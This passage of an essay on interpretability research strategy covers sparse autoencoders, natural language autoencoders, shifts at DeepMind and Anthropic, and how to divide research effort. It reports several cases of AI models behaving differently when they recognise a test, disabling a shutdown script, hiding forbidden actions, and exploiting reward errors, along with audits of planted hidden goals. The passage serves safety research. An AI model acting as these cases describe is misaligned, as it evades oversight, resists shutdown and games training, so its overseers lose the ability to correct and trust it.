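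The signal matched the waveform predicted for the merger of two black holes, of about 36 and 29 solar masses, some 1.3 billion light years away. They formed one black hole of 62 solar masses, and the remaining three solar masses became gravitational waves. One search compared the data with about 250,000 predicted waveforms. Some of that many waveforms will resemble noise, so the team again used time shifts to estimate the rate of false alarms, which was below one in 203,000 years. The discovery didn't depend on looking for a particular waveform, because the search without a waveform model had found the signal first, within three minutes, with a false-alarm rate below one in 22,500 years.

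The team also had to rule out another injection. LIGO reports that the injection software was still under development at the time and that an immediate check found no trace of a false signal. Physicists have since made more than 300 further detections, so a mistake about the first one is even less likely to matter.

### What interpretability has and lacks

Interpretability has no prediction as precise as the chirp. The linear representation hypothesis and superposition don't specify how many features a language model has, how many are active at once or how much their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues' pentagon was an exact result, but they had chosen the network's features themselves. Garg and colleagues' formulas relate a layer's width to the total number of features and the number active at once, but nobody knows either number for a real language model.

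The OthelloGPT experiments support the weak form of linearity without using an SAE, just as the pulsar results supported the existence of gravitational waves without relying on LIGO. No comparable independent evidence supports the strong form, and Cammarata has withdrawn the best-known example of superposition in a trained network.

SAE research also advanced in stages, from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet in less than a year, and abandoning an SAE wastes much less money than abandoning a 4-kilometre vacuum tube. But LIGO's builders could measure their progress towards a sensitivity they had reason to think would be enough to detect gravitational waves, whereas SAE researchers improved reconstruction scores without knowing what score, if any, would show they had found a model's features.

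Interpretability researchers also use tests with planted answers, and SAEs have done poorly on artificial data with known features. AuditBench comes closest to a blind injection, because its investigating agent didn't know which behaviour the researchers had planted. However, every model had a planted behaviour. A closer copy of LIGO's exercise would mix models with and without planted behaviours into routine audits, so that auditors had to decide whether there was anything to find.

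The most serious gap is that a null result from an SAE means very little. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a feature for deception, and the SAE would find such a feature 9 per cent of the time, the best recovery rate of three of the four designs on Korznikov and colleagues' heavy-tailed data. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability falls only to

0.5 × 0.91 / (0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5) = 0.48.

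With a recovery rate of 97 per cent, it would fall to 0.03. Nobody knows the real rate for rare features in a language model, so an auditor can't yet tell which calculation is closer to the truth.

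## How researchers can divide their effort while the hypotheses are open

Researchers have to choose projects now, although nobody knows how much an SAE misses or how far the two hypotheses hold. By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had turned towards practical safety problems, while other groups still hoped to explain networks completely using new methods.

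### Choosing problems by their use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that the field had produced useful partial explanations but that near-complete ones still seemed far off. They now begin with a "North Star", a goal that would help make very capable AI safe, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming. They can rarely study that goal directly, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that would show progress if solved. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

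The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for test recognition from the activations, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, although the DeepMind team would have expected them to help. The vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could itself have caused the model to misbehave. The DeepMind team mentions this possibility but doesn't think it happened.

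In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

The policy grew partly out of regret about SAEs. The team says that in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 results, it learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable, because it was improving reconstruction scores and nobody knew what score would be good enough. It learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. It now aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and it advises people who reach their deadline without a proxy task to extend the project at most once.

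A proxy task can mislead as badly as a reconstruction score. The DeepMind team gives the example that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss real deception. The team also holds projects on toy models to a higher standard, since toy models may have quirks that don't carry over to large ones. That standard makes sense for research into how models behave, but less sense for testing methods, because researchers can count what a method misses only in a system whose contents they already know.

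### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to break networks down into readable components and describe how they interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

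Part of the reason is that there is more misbehaviour to explain. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less useful for explaining their behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This limits the usefulness of DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first. Reading the reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour, but it would explain less about a model that does more of its reasoning without writing it out.

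Anthropic still works on the older tools. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June introduced a new variety of SAE. In the October issue, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described the J++ lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. An earlier version averaged many estimates of how small changes in an activation affect later ones, and some of these estimates were very noisy. The new version groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The result is still one linear map per layer, so the lens relies on the weak form of the linear hypothesis, but it could work with or without superposition.

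The main objection to both changes of strategy is that short-term tasks may take effort away from the basic science that later tools need. In the comments on DeepMind's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that people can seldom say in advance what an important discovery will be good for. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, especially before they had developed them.

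The DeepMind team accepts that this might be right, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. They argue only that the next researcher to pick a project should probably pick a practical one, because more people already do open-ended research than its value justifies. They also find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Their argument was stronger in December 2025 than a year later, when Anthropic's team had also moved toward practical work.

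A post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that task scores will push out understanding even where researchers intend to pursue both. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort that rival methods on the same task don't require, so the projects that survive will be those that score best, whether or not they explain anything. This is a real risk, but a task can also measure understanding. In one exercise that the DeepMind team recommends, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it.

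### Full explanations by other routes

Cammarata wants researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits instead of training a second model to extract a hypothetical list of features. They would run large numbers of quick experiments, many of them using AI agents. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some evidence that neurons are useful for this work. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, with no further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

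Anyone who trains an SAE should now show that it does better than the model's own neurons, which require no extra training. But these results don't establish that a list of neurons would explain the network, because a model may use hundreds of thousands of them for one token.

Parameter decomposition, the approach behind VPD, takes another route. Researchers write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

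W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how strongly the input points along v and produces an output of that size along u. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. Removing the others should barely change the network's output on that input.

The French-and-law layer shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the next layer only copies the two numbers. Researchers could split the copying into one piece for each number, or into one for the French direction and one for the law direction, and both pairs add up to the same weights. A French text unrelated to law gives a vector such as (1.2, 1.6). Copying that vector takes both pieces of the first pair but only the French piece of the second, so the second pair scores better under the method.

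Sharkey, who works on parameter decomposition, argues that it gives "feature" a clearer meaning, namely a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Adam Shai replied by replacing "parameter" with "activation" in the argument, and found that it worked about as well for the older methods. Sharkey answered that parameter decomposition resembles the older methods because it is meant to fix their problems. Shai has a point, because each piece still reads and writes along a single direction, and researchers still have to assume that the description with the fewest active pieces is the one the network uses. The advantage of parameter decomposition is that researchers can check the pieces against the actual weights.

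One objection to all these routes is that safety may not require full understanding. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarises Nanda's view this way: tools that detect 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help if researchers combine them with other techniques. How much they help depends on which concepts they miss. If they mostly miss rare ones, as SAEs did on planted data, they could miss a rare kind of deception despite a high average detection rate.

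### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids some of the disputed assumptions by turning an activation vector into ordinary English and then back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs at Anthropic from two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training reduces

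loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

Training adjusts the reconstructor so that its vectors more closely match the originals. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to the best reconstructions.

An NLA has no dictionary of directions and no rule that only a few features can be active. In principle it could describe a circle or an onion code as easily as a single direction, and it doesn't need anyone to label latents afterwards. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as its main attraction, since the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". But the method needs other assumptions that nobody has confirmed:

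- **Words are enough.** The trained NLAs accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. The rest may be unimportant, or it may be hard to put into English.
- **A description that allows good reconstruction is true.** The loss doesn't reward truth, or even readability. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved, so the two networks had in effect invented a private code.
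- **The first stage of training doesn't determine the answer.** To prevent such codes, the researchers first taught the verbalizer to reproduce summaries of the text that led to each activation, written by Claude Opus 4.5. This alone accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation, and the style of the summaries persisted. The verbalizer may therefore describe what a text is about better than what the model is doing with it.
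- **The verbalizer reads the activation instead of guessing.** NLAs invent details. Given a text about a royal dynasty, one might name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers found that themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens.

The NLA also relies on the SAE's assumption that squared error is a good guide to importance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation vector to length 1. If a dangerous idea accounts for 1 per cent of a vector's squared length, leaving it out adds about 0.01 to the error on that vector, and almost nothing to the average error if the idea is rare.

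Despite these doubts, editing the descriptions had predictable effects on the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme, the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, turned both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's line then rhymed on "mouse" or "house". The description evidently captured something the model used, but this check adds a vector, so it depends on features being written along directions.

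They also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit errors in how AI training scores responses. It had learned about these errors from invented documents. An AI agent with an NLA could discover this without access to the training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help. But the verbalizer was itself a copy of the altered model, so it might have drawn on what it learned from the documents rather than on information in the activation. That difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the secret, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the activation contained.

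*The pragmatic interpretability trap* dismisses NLAs as failures on both counts, because researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a claim and the claim may be invented. This judgment is too harsh if auditors treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with steering, attribution graphs and searches of the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also chose the layer for the Haiku test because earlier research had found a relevant feature there. This practical tool therefore depended on years of less practical work, which supports the worry about neglecting basic science.

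### Whether the field has a paradigm

How widely researchers should spread their effort depends partly on how mature the field is. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described a cycle in which a new field begins without agreed concepts or methods, then adopts a paradigm, which is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Researchers solve puzzles within the paradigm, which Kuhn called normal science, until too many problems remain unsolved. A crisis follows, and the field eventually adopts a new paradigm.

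Sharkey counts the concepts and methods that interpretability took from neuroscience as a paradigm, although people often say the field is still at the first stage. Within that paradigm, Sharkey describes two smaller "waves". In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could contribute just by showing that a network had readable structure. That wave ended in a crisis over polysemantic neurons. The second began in 2022 with superposition, and Sharkey wrote in 2025 that it had recently entered a crisis too.

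A commenter, TsviBT, asked what word should replace "pre-paradigmatic" for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Shai suspected that most people who use the term mean only that the current paradigm isn't good enough. Sharkey conceded that the field might well be pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning instead of neuroscience, but he wasn't sure that whether it is pre-paradigmatic should change what anyone does.

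The number of researchers who should take the same approach could depend on whether the field is in normal science or in crisis. Normal science benefits when many researchers share tools and work on similar puzzles, but a field in crisis needs rivals to its main approach. Cammarata thinks that rapid normal science on neurons can begin now, but outsiders have had little time to check the findings behind that view. Until they have checked them, it is safer to plan for a crisis.

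### Spreading the bets

Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its revisions lead to discoveries and degenerating if they don't, a test critics applied to the amyloid hypothesis. Supporters of either kind of programme protect a hard core of claims and adjust only the assumptions around it. In SAE research, the core was that networks store sparse features as overlapping directions, and researchers adjusted the dictionary's size, the penalty and the rule for choosing active latents. By 2025 these adjustments had improved reconstruction much more clearly than practical results, which suggests a degenerating programme. But the switch to "mine and yours" labels in OthelloGPT was progressive, so someone could reasonably lose faith in SAEs and keep working with directions.

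Lakatos set no deadline for giving up on a degenerating programme, because it can recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that scientists can use a standard without a deadline to excuse any amount of stubbornness. Lakatos answered that scientists may stay with a failing programme if they are honest about the risk, but that journals and funders may refuse to support them.

Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do better if some of its members work on the less promising approach. Suppose ten researchers can each take one of two routes to the same goal. Route A can work with probability 0.6 and route B with probability 0.3, independently of each other. If a route can work, each person on it has a 30 per cent chance of success. With n people on route A, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

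0.6 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ),

and for route B, 0.3 replaces 0.6. If all ten choose route A because it looks better, the chance of success is 58 per cent. If three of them switch to route B, the chance that somebody succeeds rises to 64 per cent, which is the best they can do. The tenth person on route A adds only 0.7 percentage points, but would add nearly 4 as the first person on route B.

Kitcher noticed that ambition can produce such a split without any planning. If the people on a route share its chance of success equally, the tenth person on route A has a 5.8 per cent chance of getting the credit, but would have a 9 per cent chance alone on route B. In 2003 Michael Strevens used similar reasoning to defend the custom of rewarding only the first person to make a discovery. Repeating a discovery usually benefits society little, so this custom gives people a reason to work where they are likely to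 add something.

These incentives are weaker in interpretability. Managers assign many researchers to projects, and people in the field rarely agree that anyone has reached the goal. The second person to obtain a result may also be more useful than the first, because many early SAE results disappeared when someone improved the baseline.

Kevin Zollman showed how a community can abandon a good idea even if all its members are sensible. He simulated scientists who choose between two methods, look at the results and switch to whichever seems better. When everyone saw everyone else's results immediately, a run of unlucky results could lead them all to drop the better method, and then nobody collected the data that would have corrected the mistake. Communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were right more often. Communities with more stubborn members were also right more often,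 provided they didn't stay divided for too long.

Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach tissue, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later used simulations to show that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, mainly when it is hard to tell which method is better. Interpretability may well be such a case. One long-standing sceptic, commenting on DeepMind's post, blamed the dominance of a single approach partly on the field's deference to admired researchers. Such deference would have the same effect as the dense network in Zollman's simulation.

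### When a test is worth its cost

An individual team also has to decide whether to test a premise before building on it. Suppose a team thinks its premise is true with probability 0.6. Building the tool gains 100 if the premise is true and loses 70 if it is false, while a safe alternative gains 10. The numbers are invented, but the method works with any others. Building at once is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 70 = 32.

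Now suppose that a test costs 5 and gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the premise is true. It supports the premise in 56 per cent of cases, made up of 48 per cent in which the premise is true and 8 per cent in which it is false. In the other 44 per cent, the team's belief in the premise falls to 0.27, and the safe alternative becomes the better choice. Testing first is therefore worth

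0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 70 + 0.44 × 10 − 5 = 41.8.

With a test that is only 55 per cent accurate, a bad result lowers the team's belief only to 0.55. Building would still be worth about 24, more than the 10 from the safe option, so the team would build whatever the result. Testing first would therefore lower the expected value by 5, to 27, without changing the decision. In this example, a test has to be about 69 per cent accurate to be worth running.

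Some standard scores for SAEs resemble the weaker test. When Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of an SAE at random values, its interpretability score hardly changed, so that score is weak evidence about whether an SAE has found the model's features.

The test's value also depends on how confident the decision-maker already is. A team that initially puts the probability of the hypothesis above about 0.78 would build even after a bad result from the 80 per cent test, so it has no reason to run the test. The most confident researchers may therefore skip the most useful tests without being careless, and someone with more doubts, or a funder, has to pay for them.

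Changing one number at a time gives these values:

| Situation | Build at once | Test first, 80% accurate | Test first, 55% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 32 | 41.8 | 27 |
| A false premise costs 10 instead of 70 | 56 | 51 | 51 |
| Waiting for the test cuts all gains by a fifth | 32 | 31.3 | 15 |
| The test costs 1 instead of 5 | 32 | 45.8 | 31 |

The second row describes a tool that keeps much of its value even if the theory behind it is wrong. The team would build the tool either way, so testing the theory first is not worth the effort.

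### Short timelines and automated experiments

If very capable AI is only a few years away, delay uses up much of the time left, and the third row of the table becomes more realistic. The DeepMind team argues that short timelines favor working on today's models, and it expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to them. If that expectation is wrong, a steering vector for a current model may be of little use. The team suggests that people who expect very different systems should prefer questions that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition.

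AI-run experiments, however, strengthen the case for testing because they take less time and fewer resources. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons and carry out audits, and a team can often start building while agents run the test. But a test helps only if its result could change the decision. A test with 55 per cent accuracy would add nothing to the 32 that the team expects from building immediately, even if the test used no resources.

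Agents could also run many weak tests and combine them. If each test were right 55 per cent of the time, the majority of about 70 independent tests would be right 80 per cent of the time. Tests that all used the same model, texts and scoring method wouldn't be independent, because they would share mistakes. Agents can also try thousands of analyses and report the best, which is how depression researchers produced so many false associations. Because automated researchers can do this, and will probably improve whatever score people give them, it becomes more important to fix the analysis in advance and to have tests with known answers.

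### Practices for researchers, teams and funders

A researcher can start by listing the assumptions a tool depends on, separating those it needs to work from those it needs to explain the network. This advice is a judgement, since nobody has compared researchers who do this with those who don't, but it takes only an afternoon. The researcher can then run the easiest test that could change the plan. The calculation supports this if the researcher's estimates of belief and accuracy are roughly right.

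The evidence for using strong baselines is much better. Simple linear probes beat SAEs in several large comparisons, and tests with partly random SAEs showed that scores researchers had trusted were weak measures. Researchers should therefore compare any new method with prompting, a probe, single neurons and a version of the method with random parts.

Teams should agree on a stopping condition before they begin, and ask someone outside the project to apply it. DeepMind's two-week limit is a judgement based on its own experience, and it would be far too short for a gravitational-wave detector. The right interval depends on how soon a working method should show results. Good evidence also supports blind tests, such as LIGO's use of false signals.

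Teams should also prefer tools and data that will still be useful if the hypothesis is wrong. Brain scans for amyloid, for example, remain useful for choosing patients and checking drugs, whatever turns out to cause most dementia. In interpretability, labelled datasets, models with planted behaviours and ways to record and change activations would all still be useful if the superposition hypothesis were wrong, but a very large SAE dictionary might not be. These examples make the practice plausible, but they don't establish how much a team should give up for the extra safety.

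Funders are better placed than teams to support rival approaches, because a team usually has to believe in its own. The case for supporting rivals rests mostly on Kitcher's argument and Zollman's simulations. Historical evidence supports it only weakly, since nobody knows what Alzheimer's researchers would have found if the money had been divided differently. A funder doesn't have to split money equally, but should give each serious rival enough to produce a result that could change someone's mind, and should pay sceptics to repeat the main findings.

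Competing approaches also need some independence from one another. Goodfire has done much of the recent work on both neurons and parameter decomposition, and The Information has reported talks between Goodfire and OpenAI that could change Goodfire's priorities. A funder who wants both approaches to continue should support at least one group outside Goodfire for each.
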